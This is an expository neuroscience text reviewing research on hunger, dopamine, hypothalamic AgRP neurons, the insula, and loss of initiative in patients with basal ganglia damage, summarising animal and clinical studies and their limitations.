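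Amygdala lesions may have affected the medial frontal cortex more than recordings from single neurons suggest. In *Amygdala input differentially influences prefrontal local field potential and single neuron encoding*, Stoll, Mosher and colleagues (2017) analysed local field potentials recorded in the same two regions before and after the lesions. A local field potential is the combined electrical activity of many cells around an electrode, and it partly reflects the signals that a region receives. In the orbitofrontal cortex, it varied with the amount of reward, and the lesions weakened this relationship, as they did in single neurons. In the medial frontal cortex, it mainly reflected which image the monkey was about to choose, and the lesions weakened this too. So the amygdala seems to help the medial frontal cortex with choosing, even if cells there can register value without it.

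The value signals that remain without the amygdala could come from several other inputs to the orbitofrontal cortex. Murray and Fellows describe how signals about taste, smell and the state of the internal organs converge there with visual information. Murray and Rudebeck point to the inner part of the mediodorsal nucleus, a region of the thalamus that has strong connections with the orbitofrontal cortex and also receives fibres from the basal forebrain. Damage to this part of the nucleus disrupts performance on the devaluation test, much as losing the amygdala does. Dopamine neurons are another possible source.

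These animals also still had a hypothalamus and a brainstem. A monkey without an amygdala gets hungry, enjoys its food and stops eating when it is full. It can learn that a new object is worth choosing, but it learns this by finding food under the object while hungry. The cortex may be able to store and compare values once it has them, but in all of these experiments structures beneath it were still making food rewarding.

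## Hunger in rats and mice: the hypothalamus, dopamine and the cortex

Hunger, which monkeys keep after losing the amygdala, is one of the easiest innate drives to study. Researchers can cause it by withholding food, end it with a meal, and measure it by how much an animal eats or how hard it will work for food. Since 1951, experiments on rats and mice have separated abilities that a hungry animal normally uses together: sensing that the body needs energy, knowing where food is, enjoying it, and getting up to eat it.

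### Rats that starved beside their food

In 1951 the physiologists Bal Anand and John Brobeck used electric current to destroy a small area of the lateral hypothalamus on both sides in rats. The rats stopped eating and starved, even with food in the cage. Rats with damage on only one side kept eating. Anand and Brobeck called the area a "feeding center", and for about twenty years many researchers thought that hunger arose there.

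Rats with this damage usually stopped drinking too, but many recovered if experimenters kept them alive by feeding them through a tube. The psychologists Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein described four stages of recovery in 1962:

| Stage | Eating | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses all food | Refuses water |
| 2 | Eats a little wet, tasty food, but too little to survive | Refuses water |
| 3 | Eats enough wet, tasty food to keep its weight up, but refuses dry food when dehydrated | Refuses plain water, but accepts sweetened water |
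| 4 | Lives on dry food | Drinks water, but almost only while eating |

Rats in the fourth stage looked healthy but still responded poorly to what their bodies needed. They sipped water to wash down dry food, but did not drink more when they were dehydrated. Epstein and Teitelbaum later found that recovered rats did not eat more when given insulin, which lowers blood sugar and makes healthy rats eat more. Their eating seemed to depend more on the taste and texture of food than on a shortage of energy.

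In 1965 Teitelbaum and Jan Cytawa found evidence that the cortex contributes to this recovery. They put potassium chloride on the surface of the cortex, which sets off a wave that temporarily silences its cells. Healthy rats soon started eating again, but recovered rats again refused food and water for much longer. The cortex may therefore have helped keep the recovered rats eating, along with the surviving structures beneath it. But the treatment might disrupt any fragile, newly recovered behaviour, whether or not it depends on the cortex.

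### Severed dopamine fibres

Dopamine fibres run through and beside the lateral hypothalamus on their way from the midbrain to the striatum. The current that destroyed the hypothalamic cells also cut these fibres, so either loss could have stopped the rats from eating.

In 1971 the Swedish pharmacologist Urban Ungerstedt destroyed the dopamine fibres in rats but left most of the hypothalamus intact. He used 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that dopamine neurons absorb and that kills them. These rats also stopped eating and drinking and needed tube feeding to survive.

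Besides ignoring food, rats with either kind of damage moved very little and often failed to turn towards a touch, a smell or a sight. But they were still able to make these movements. In 1976 John Marshall, David Levitan and Edward Stricker showed that rats that hardly moved after losing their dopamine could swim when put in a tank of water. It seems that an emergency could make them move even when food could not.

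Other experimenters killed the hypothalamic cells and spared the fibres. Winn, Tarbuck and Dunnett did this in 1984 with ibotenic acid, the same poison that produced only temporary sleepiness in monkeys. Their rats briefly stopped eating and drinking, but did not become sluggish or inattentive. Afterwards the rats ate enough to live on, but responded weakly when the experimenters dehydrated them or deprived their cells of glucose.

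Anand and Brobeck's lesions had therefore caused a loss of both dopamine and hypothalamic cells. The loss of dopamine explains most of the failure to act, and the loss of hypothalamic cells explains why recovered rats didn't adjust their eating and drinking to their needs.

Even a lesion that spares the fibres destroys neighbouring cells in the lateral hypothalamus that have opposite effects on appetite, so it shows only the net result. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* (Fu, Minokoshi and Nakajima, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers switched on one type of cell at a time in mice. Switching on the cells that release GABA made mice seek food and eat more. Switching on those that release glutamate reduced the appetite of hungry mice and made them avoid the place where the cells had been switched on.

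### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Toxins kill whole neurons, which also removes the other chemicals those neurons release besides dopamine. In 1995 the geneticists Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter removed only the dopamine. They disabled the gene for an enzyme that neurons need to make both dopamine and noradrenaline, then restored it in the cells that make noradrenaline. The mice were born with their dopamine neurons in place but unable to make dopamine.

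The pups seemed normal for about two weeks. They then stopped gaining weight, moved less and less, and died of starvation within a few weeks of birth. Daily injections of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, kept them alive. After each injection, the mice moved around and ate for several hours. When the drug wore off, they sat still and ate almost nothing until the next injection. Doctors give L-dopa to people with Parkinson's disease and occasionally to apathetic patients.

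Mice that cannot make leptin, a hormone from body fat that reduces hunger, normally overeat and become obese. In 2000 Palmiter's group bred mice that could make neither leptin nor dopamine. These mice also starved without L-dopa, even though they had the bodily signals that normally cause overeating.

In 2001 the same group used a virus to restore dopamine production in these mice, but only in parts of the striatum. Mice with dopamine restored in the upper part ate ordinary food again without L-dopa, and built nests. Restoring it in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum, brought back exploration. Dopamine in the striatum was therefore enough for feeding, even though most of the dopamine that normally reaches the cortex was still missing.

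In 2003 Cannon and Palmiter reported that mice without dopamine preferred sweetened water to plain water, even when the sweetener was saccharin, which has no calories. The mice drank little overall, but their preference for sweetened water was normal.

In a study published in 2005, Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues then tested whether mice without dopamine could learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held food. Untreated mice moved too little to show whether they had learned anything, so the researchers gave some of them caffeine, which got them moving. They later gave these mice L-dopa and put them back in the maze. The mice chose the arm with the food, so they had learned where it was while they had no dopamine. The researchers concluded that a mouse needs dopamine to seek a reward but not to like it or to learn where it is.

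The caffeine makes this conclusion less certain, because caffeine blocks receptors on some of the same cells in the striatum that dopamine acts on, and so may have partly replaced dopamine in the circuits involved in learning. Dopamine also matters for some kinds of learning. In 2011 Flagel, Clark and colleagues found that rats that came to treat a food signal as attractive in itself needed dopamine to learn this, while rats that just went to the food tray when the signal appeared could learn without it.

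Experiments on adult rats support the conclusion about liking. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum and would have starved without tube feeding. When the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do. When the researchers made the rats ill after a sweet taste, the rats later reacted to that taste with disgust, so they could still learn that a taste had become bad. However, brainstem circuits can produce these facial reactions, so the reactions do not prove that the cortex registers pleasure.

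On this evidence, an animal can know where food is and react to it as good while doing almost nothing to get it. Intact knowledge and preferences don't guarantee action, because action also depends on dopamine from the midbrain. The evidence does not show that the cortex can produce preferences by itself, because these animals still had the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the brainstem.

### AgRP neurons

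Researchers can now control a much smaller group of hypothalamic cells than Anand and Brobeck destroyed. These AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related protein they make, lie in the arcuate nucleus at the base of the hypothalamus. They respond to hormones that reflect the body's energy reserves. Ghrelin, which rises during a fast, excites them, while leptin and insulin inhibit them.

In *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (2023), So, Hu and colleagues removed the ghrelin receptor from only the AgRP neurons of mice. Ghrelin injections made normal mice eat more and work harder for food, but had neither effect in the altered mice. After six hours without food, the altered mice also took about twice as long as normal mice to find a buried piece of breakfast cereal.

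In 2005 Serge Luquet, Palmiter and colleagues tested whether mice need AgRP neurons. They gave these neurons a receptor for diphtheria toxin, which mouse cells normally lack, so that an injection of the toxin would kill only those neurons. Adult mice ate far less within days of the injection and starved. Mice that received the toxin as newborns grew up and ate almost normally.

The difference suggests that a newborn brain can develop another way to control feeding, while an adult brain cannot do so fast enough to keep the animal alive. If the researchers had tested only newborns, they could have concluded that AgRP neurons hardly matter for eating.

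The animals may also compensate less fully than their weight suggests. In 2015 Denis, Luquet and colleagues found that mice without AgRP neurons ate too little ordinary food after a fast, but ate a normal amount if the food was rich and tasty. The rats that recovered from hypothalamic lesions also ate tasty food long before they ate ordinary food. Taste seems able to drive eating partly independently of the body's need for energy.

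The adult mice may have starved because the sudden loss of their AgRP neurons made them feel something like nausea, not simply because they had lost their hunger. AgRP neurons normally inhibit cells in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region that reduces appetite when an animal is ill. When AgRP neurons die suddenly, those cells become overactive. In 2009 Wu, Boyle and Palmiter gave adult mice a drug that partly replaced the missing inhibition, and the mice went on eating while their AgRP neurons died. They kept eating after the researchers stopped the drug, so adult brains can also adapt if they have enough time.

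According to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025), some studies found that adult mice ate less or refused food completely after their AgRP neurons were killed, while others did not. Studies that activate these neurons have produced much more consistent results.

### What happens when researchers switch hunger on

AgRP neurons are active in hungry mice, but they go quiet within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. It was therefore unclear how they could cause eating, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tried to explain in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*.

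The researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage. They then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. They did this the first time, so they didn't need to learn anything about the stimulation beforehand.

One minute of light raised food intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with longer stimulation and levelled off at about 30 minutes. Delaying the food until half an hour after the light reduced the effect only slightly. Chen and colleagues infer that the signal builds up downstream of the AgRP neurons and lasts after they stop firing.

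They also gave the mice a lever that delivered food, and each pellet required more presses than the last. After an hour of stimulation, the mice pressed this lever 223 times on average and pressed one that delivered nothing 28 times, so they were not just restless. Without stimulation, the same well-fed mice pressed very little. When the researchers instead activated neurons that cause thirst, mice drank a great deal while the light was on, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. Hunger and thirst therefore use different mechanisms.

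Researchers have found the activity of AgRP neurons to be both unpleasant and rewarding. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, suggest that both findings are right, because the hunger these neurons produce is unpleasant by itself but makes eating much more rewarding.

### How hunger reaches the dopamine neurons

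AgRP neurons strongly affect the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area, although they have no direct connection to them. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to go to one opening for food after one tone and to another for water after a different tone. They recorded from individual dopamine neurons during the task. Most responded to both tones, so they were not divided into food cells and water cells.

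The researchers then used a drug to activate the AgRP neurons of mice that had eaten and drunk freely. These mice completed 65 per cent of food trials correctly, compared with 22 per cent after an injection of salt water. The proportion of dopamine neurons that responded to the food tone rose from 55 to 87 per cent, and the average response more than doubled. The response to the water tone did not increase. The mice already knew what both tones meant, so activating the hunger neurons made only the food tone more important to them.

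Bacharach and colleagues found that activating AgRP neurons caused no sustained release of dopamine by itself, but roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching dopamine neurons. When food then appeared, the nucleus accumbens received a much larger burst of dopamine than it did without the activation. Activation did not increase the burst produced by a plastic tube, and it reduced the burst produced by cocaine. The effect on food depended mainly on AgRP fibres in the nearby paraventricular hypothalamus. Blocking these fibres reduced both the extra dopamine and the extra eating.

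They also silenced dopamine neurons briefly. Silencing them for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced eating over the next half hour, but silencing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute had no effect. When they silenced the neurons only as a mouse approached food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less. Palmiter's mice, by contrast, hardly approached anything. A brief interruption probably leaves enough background dopamine for a mouse to walk to its food, but not enough to start a proper meal.

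Hunger and learning overlap more than these experiments suggest. In *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling*, Reichenbach, Clarke and colleagues (2022) removed an enzyme that AgRP neurons use to sense the body's energy supply. In brain slices, 44 per cent of the altered cells responded to a change in glucose, compared with 81 per cent of normal ones. Mice with the altered cells were just as good as other mice at learning to work for food, but they worked less for sugar during a fast and released less dopamine when they ate peanut butter.

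Besides affecting effort, a drive may help an animal to learn some facts in the first place, perhaps by making them worth attending to. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons had trouble learning which places and surroundings were associated with food. Losing only the AgRP neurons that project to the paraventricular thalamus, a small area near the midline of the thalamus, had a similar effect.

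### Hunger in the insula

The same part of the thalamus is on a route from the hunger neurons to the cortex. In *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, Livneh, Ramesh and colleagues (2017) found this route by watching individual neurons in the insula of awake mice. The mouse insula is hard to reach with an ordinary microscope, so they inserted a tiny prism that worked like a periscope.

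The mice had learned to recognise pictures that came before a sweet liquid food, a bitter liquid or water. When the mice were hungry, many neurons in the insula responded to the picture that meant food. Once the mice were full, the same neurons stopped responding to it. According to Harvard Medical School's *The Hunger Gates*, the mice needed these neurons to react to the food pictures.

The researchers then activated the AgRP neurons of the full mice. The mice started seeking food again, and the insula responded to the food picture much as it had during real hunger, even though the body's signals of fullness were still reaching it. Nobody had retrained the mice, so their brains must have kept the link between picture and food while they were full. Activating these neurons in the hypothalamus changed how strongly the cortex responded to a picture the mice had already learned.

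By tracing connections and blocking them one at a time, Livneh and colleagues worked out this route:

1. AgRP neurons in the arcuate nucleus send fibres to the paraventricular thalamus.
2. The paraventricular thalamus projects to the basolateral amygdala.
3. The basolateral amygdala projects to the insula.

This may help explain why monkeys without an amygdala keep choosing a food they have just filled up on. If a similar route exists in monkeys, losing the amygdala would stop information about hunger from reaching the cortex, which would keep using the food's old value. This explanation is uncertain because the monkeys' main problem may lie in the orbitofrontal cortex, and they may also have lost other functions of the amygdala.

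Hunger also changes how other parts of the cortex respond. Mamaligas and colleagues mention experiments in which depriving mice of food changed how the postrhinal cortex, a visual area, responded to food pictures, possibly by the same route. Fu and colleagues describe many neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex that responded to sugar solution when the monkey was hungry but not when it was full.

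Hunger changes cortical activity in people too, although the evidence is indirect. Wright, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Differential effects of hunger and satiety on insular cortex*, scanned 19 people after a night without food and, on another day, after breakfast. After the fast, activity in the left hypothalamus rose and fell more closely with activity in part of the frontal lobe. Differences in blood sugar accounted for at least some of the change. The scans could not show whether the hypothalamus influenced the cortex, the cortex influenced the hypothalamus, or blood sugar affected both.

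The cortex also influences the deeper structures. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment in which activating insula neurons that project to the basolateral amygdala made mice lick plain water more, as if it tasted sweet. Activating insula neurons that project to the central amygdala made mice lick less, as if the water were bitter. Activity that starts in the cortex can therefore make something attractive or unpleasant, at least in an animal that still has an amygdala.

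### The body's real state and the state a mouse acts on

In 2017, Livneh and colleagues measured brief responses to pictures. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, examined the insula's background activity between pictures. As hungry mice ate or thirsty mice drank, this activity slowly changed from one pattern to another. It tracked how much food or water the body needed, even when the mouse's behavior did not match this need.

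To separate the body's actual state from the drive to eat or drink, the researchers activated hunger or thirst neurons in mice that had just eaten and drunk their fill. The mice went back to seeking food or water, but the background activity in the insula still matched that of a sated mouse. The cortex was receiving correct information about the body, but the mice acted on the artificial drive instead. Registering the body's state in the cortex is evidently not enough to determine what an animal wants, at least when the hypothalamus is sending a different signal.

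When a hungry mouse saw the food picture, activity in its insula also shifted briefly towards the pattern seen in a full mouse. Livneh and colleagues interpret this as a prediction of the body's future state. Prilutski and Livneh (2022), in *Physiological needs*, add that the change in activity that tracks a lack of water is independent of the change that tracks arousal, so insula activity does not just reflect how awake or excited the mouse is.

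The insula also tracks other bodily states. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (2025) reviews recordings from the rear of the insula in mice, where neurons responded to thirst and drug-induced sickness. They also tracked a defensive state that lasted more than an hour after electric shocks. Mice needed activity in this area during the shocks to become more cautious afterwards about where they went, but they did not need it to learn which signal predicted a shock. So this part of the cortex may help keep a bad state going after a deeper part of the brain has started it.

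Predictions can also activate hunger neurons. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, found that AgRP neurons quickly became active when a mouse's surroundings suggested that it was about to go without food. The signal reached them from cells in the paraventricular hypothalamus that respond to expected changes in energy. The mouse has to recognise its surroundings and remember what followed them before, which probably involves the cortex or hippocampus. If the cortex is involved, it can bring on hunger before the body runs short of energy, but it does so by acting on the hypothalamus.

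The insula's predictions also help prepare the body for food. *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis* (Litvak, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the insula has a short burst of activity just before a meal begins. The body needs this burst to release insulin in advance and to control blood sugar and fats normally afterwards.

Such a burst could help a mouse decide to eat, or it could come after the decision. Prilutski and Livneh think both may happen, but they point out that the insula's predictions, unlike its background activity, depended on what the mouse was doing. They suggest that in some cases other parts of the brain choose an action first, and the insula then predicts the action's effects so that the body can prepare.

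## People who stop acting on their own after basal ganglia damage

Mice that cannot make dopamine can learn where food is but hardly ever go to get it. Some people enter a similar state after damage to the basal ganglia, and they can describe it. They may sit for hours doing nothing without getting bored, and when asked what they are thinking about, they often say their mind is empty. Yet they answer questions sensibly, and some can solve difficult problems when another person sets them.

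The basal ganglia are a main route by which drives and rewards influence the cortex. In the clearest cases, scans show damage to the basal ganglia but none to the cortex, hypothalamus, amygdala or brainstem. These patients help show what an experienced adult cortex does when it still has its knowledge but gets little help turning it into action.

In 1922 the French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud coined "athymhormia", from the Greek for mood and impulse, to describe the inertia of some patients with schizophrenia. They guessed that the cause lay in deep brain structures, including the striatum. In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Habib (2004) recalls reviving the word with Michel Poncet in 1988 to describe two patients with tiny strokes in the striatum. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane had already described similar patients, and many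 researchers now use his group's term, "auto-activation deficit".

### The professor and the businessman

One of Habib's two patients was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and enjoyed gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. An MRI showed small strokes on both sides of the brain, mainly in the head of the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum. His cortex had not shrunk, and the white matter of his frontal lobes looked normal.

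The professor's memory and concentration were normal and his general intellectual level was high, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing the rule, and the examiner says only whether each choice is right. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. His reasoning may have been impaired, but the test also requires people to keep coming up with new ideas unprompted, which he had largely stopped doing.

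His condition did not change over the next seven years. He taught occasionally and went to board meetings, but never spoke first. At his appointments he sat silent and motionless until the neurologist asked a question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about while he sat there, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. He had no appetite and ate because he thought he ought to.

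The professor could therefore still start some things himself, such as getting up in the morning, if he thought he should. He seems to have acted partly out of duty or routine rather than because he wanted to.

Laplane's first patient was a businessman who developed a brain disease after a wasp sting in 1968. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) reports that a CT scan showed dead tissue in the striatum and pallidum on both sides. His intellectual and emotional capacities were almost normal, despite what the report calls a "mental vacuum". *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) says he would lie awake on his bed for hours, asking no questions and showing no interest in anybody, but could play bridge at a high level when prompted. Bernard Baars's review *Empty mind* (2002) adds that he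 later managed to buy and read a newspaper, and that his condition surprised but did not bore him.

Bridge players have to remember cards, work out what the other players hold, plan ahead and decide for themselves which card to play. Once a game had started, the businessman could evidently pursue a goal through many choices of his own.

One of Laplane's first two patients also had strong compulsions, such as an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Habib considers compulsions inessential to the syndrome, but they show that some thoughts can still start by themselves after this kind of damage.

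### What prompting restores

Another patient stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to mow. Baars also describes a man who lay in bed for 30 minutes with an unlit cigarette between his lips. When someone asked him about it, he said he was waiting for a light.

These patients are awake and can move normally or almost normally. They do not seem depressed, because they lack the sadness and gloomy thoughts of depression. Good or bad news can still produce an appropriate emotion, but the emotion soon fades.

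Even discomfort may not get them to act. Habib cites a 19-year-old woman with damage to the pallidum on both sides from carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench one morning and found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she did not move with the shade.

It is harder to tell whether things still seem good or bad to these patients. Habib's other patient, a 64-year-old retired police officer with small strokes in the same region, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. He also seemed as satisfied eating dishes he used to dislike as eating his favourites. Mice without dopamine still prefer sweet water to plain, whereas he seems to have lost his preferences among foods. But his face had also become almost expressionless, so he may have had preferences that he did not show. Habib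 thinks such patients may still experience emotions even when they no longer express them.

Most people with basal ganglia damage do not stop acting on their own. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* (1994), Bhatia and Marsden found reports of abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of patients with caudate damage and 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus. The lentiform nucleus consists of the pallidum and the putamen, which, like the caudate, is part of the striatum. Habib cites a later series in which 15 of 25 patients with caudate strokes had abulia. Some of those 15 had damage on only one side, but Habib suspects their loss of initiative was temporary. Severe, lasting cases usually involve damage on both sides.

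### Squeezing a grip for money

Schmidt and colleagues measured how rewards affect these patients without relying on what they say. They compared 13 patients who had auto-activation deficit and damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides with 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. People with Parkinson's have too little dopamine in the striatum and are often apathetic too.

Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks:

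- In the instructed task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze.
- In the incentive task, participants could win different amounts of money, and their winnings depended on how hard they squeezed.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, as a sign of how strongly the money affected each participant.

People with auto-activation deficit and people with Parkinson's responded similarly to instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But only those with Parkinson's reliably gripped harder when more money was on offer.

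The instructed task rules out weakness or poor control of the hand as the cause. An instruction specifies the force, so the patient only has to produce it, whereas in the incentive task the patient also has to decide how much effort the money is worth. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the evaluation of possible rewards.

One explanation is Habib's model, in which three loops run through the basal ganglia, one for motivation and emotion, one for thinking and one for movement. The motivational loop normally drives the other two. If it fails, people can still think and move, but they need an outside prompt, such as a question or an order.

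Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) found in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they cannot say how much money is at stake. Matching effort to reward therefore doesn't require conscious calculation, so patients with basal ganglia damage could fail at it even with their reasoning intact. Not every brain injury disrupts this matching. In *To engage or not engage* (2023), a group of stroke patients squeezed more weakly than healthy people, but a larger reward increased effort about as much in both groups.

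The skin measurements are the weakest part of Schmidt and colleagues' argument. People can sweat from surprise or alarm as well as from desire, and the response does not show where the brain registered the money's value. The response could have depended partly on the amygdala or hypothalamus, which this kind of damage spares. The study also lacked a healthy comparison group, so both groups could have had unusually weak responses.

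### A patient who improved on dopamine drugs

In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) tested whether dopamine could restore the effect of reward. Their patient, KD, was a 41-year-old man with strokes in the inner part of the pallidum on both sides. He had been outgoing and keen on music, but after the strokes he lost his job, did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit and did not unpack his music system after moving house. He spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. His IQ was normal and he did not score as depressed.

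KD first did a task based on traffic lights. He watched a light turn from red to amber and then green, and had to move his eyes to a target once it was green. The reward in pence was

150 × e^(−t/100),

where *t* is the time in milliseconds between the green light and the eye movement. A movement after 60 milliseconds earned about 82 pence, while one after 280 milliseconds earned about 9. People take roughly 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement after a signal, so to win a large reward they have to prepare the movement before the light changes. If they moved too soon, they paid a 10 pence fine.

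Healthy men took this chance and moved early on 42 per cent of trials, including those where they were fined, compared with 8 per cent for KD. The second task had no fines. A target appeared on the left or right, and only one side paid, but that side changed from time to time. Healthy men moved their eyes slightly faster to the side that paid, but KD did not.

KD then took L-dopa. Within an hour of a single dose, he moved faster towards the rewarded side, and his early movements in the traffic-light task rose from 14 per cent in the first 100 trials to 43 per cent in the last 100. The same dose did not significantly change healthy people's reaction times or winnings. After several months the doctors withdrew L-dopa, waited four weeks and started him on ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors.

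| | Faster towards the paying side by | Average winnings per trial in the traffic-light task |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 13 milliseconds | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 1 millisecond | 14p |
| KD on L-dopa | 36 milliseconds after 12 weeks | 23p after 24 weeks |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | No significant difference | 14p |
| KD on ropinirole | 25 milliseconds | 27p |

On ropinirole, KD talked more spontaneously, took more interest in events around him and found a job. His score for lack of initiative and interest fell from 8 to 4 out of 12, which is in the normal range.

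Practice and natural recovery cannot easily explain these results, because KD's sensitivity to reward disappeared when he stopped taking L-dopa and returned on ropinirole. But the study had only one patient and no placebo. His lesions were also incomplete, so the drugs may have strengthened what remained of the loop. Adam and colleagues suggest that the drugs could have acted in several places, including the striatum, the surviving pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex.

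Dopamine treatment does not help everyone. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. He woke from a coma with severe auto-activation deficit. His doctors gradually raised his L-dopa dose to 750 milligrams a day, but it made no difference.

### Drive can return while reasoning stays impaired

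LD nevertheless regained much of his drive within three years. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and said he had started dreaming again. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent.

His thinking changed much less. He scored 99 on one reasoning test at 15 months and 92 at 36 months, close to the healthy average of 100, but he still had serious trouble with memory and with working out rules. In a card-sorting test, he could name only two correct rules at 15 months and three at 36 months, while healthy people name about 14. He could handle simple everyday activities but still needed help planning complicated ones.

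LD's drive returned without much improvement in his thinking, whereas the professor kept most of his intellect for seven years without regaining his drive. Drive and thinking therefore seem to depend on partly different circuits. Riveros and colleagues attribute LD's uneven recovery to the location of his damage. It was mainly in the upper striatum and pallidum, which they link to thinking, and spared most of the lower striatum, which they link to motivation. They also cite a patient with damage to the upper pallidum who had trouble with planning and reasoning but no loss of self-activation.

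Another patient with damage to the lower pallidum had normal test results but developed a very low mood and lost the ability to enjoy things. Damage near the motivational loop may sometimes affect how much a person enjoys things as well as whether they act. However, low mood can have many causes, and this patient had also survived a methadone overdose.

### Damage to the frontal cortex

The main objection to blaming the basal ganglia is that damage to the cortex can have a similar effect. Akinetic mutism, in which a patient looks awake but does not move or speak, can follow damage to the anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 48-year-old woman with this condition after strokes on both sides of the brain.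 Her eyes moved normally, but she did not respond to spoken or visual commands. She was also dangerously ill from an overactive thyroid, which makes her case harder to interpret.

*The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome* (2021) reports that patients had fewer problems starting actions when surgeons removed tumours from both frontal lobes but left the anterior cingulate cortex in place. Some patients, but not all, can lose this area on one side without such problems.

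Auto-activation deficit differs from akinetic mutism, since the professor usually answered when asked a question, but the two overlap. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (2020) cites a proposal that auto-activation deficit can come from damage to the pallidum, the thalamus or the upper inner part of the prefrontal cortex.

The frontal cortex may also be underactive in people whose visible damage lies elsewhere. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides who were inert but had kept their intellect. They scanned seven of the patients and found that the prefrontal cortex was using less energy than other parts of the brain. LD also had reduced blood flow in the prefrontal cortex four months after his overdose. Perhaps these patients did not act because their frontal cortex was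 working poorly, and the basal ganglia mattered only because they normally keep it active.

Habib disagrees, partly because the police officer's frontal blood flow was normal. Habib also cites a 58-year-old travelling salesman who lost all initiative after two small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and reasoning recovered over the following year but his initiative did not, so Habib argues that an underactive frontal cortex cannot explain its loss. This argument is weak, because blood flow in the salesman's medial frontal cortex stayed low throughout the year, which could still be part of the reason he did not act.

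But the cortex can become less active because it has lost input from elsewhere, even if the original damage is not there. *The anatomy of apathy* (2018) describes a patient who became apathetic after several small strokes that had not primarily damaged the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the network that includes this area was still poorly coordinated. The same review cites a study in which apathetic stroke patients had less blood flow in the basal ganglia than other stroke patients, wherever the stroke was. Damage to either the cortex or the basal ganglia can apparently disturb the other.

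### Evidence for a loop

The simplest explanation is that starting an action depends on the whole loop, which runs from the medial frontal cortex through the striatum, pallidum and thalamus and back to the cortex. Patients whose loop was damaged at a different point on each side of the brain support this. In two cases that Habib describes, the damage was to the caudate on one side and the pallidum on the other. Another patient had a stroke in the right caudate and, several years later, one in the fibres beneath the left medial frontal cortex. Athymhormia appeared only after the second stroke, when the loop was broken on both sides. This resembles the experiment in which monkeys could not adjust their choices after losing the amygdala on one side and the orbitofrontal cortex on the other.

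Lesion network mapping is a newer way to look for such circuits. Researchers record where each patient's damage is, then use brain scans of healthy people to find regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at that spot. If damage in different places causes the same symptom, the damaged spots may all be connected to one network. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) identified a network around the anterior cingulate cortex that is connected with the basal ganglia. Of the conditions compared, this network overlapped most with lesions that cause akinetic mutism. It also matched a network that other researchers had linked to apathy in a form of dementia. But the study was designed to explain aggression, and correlated activity does not show which region drives the other.

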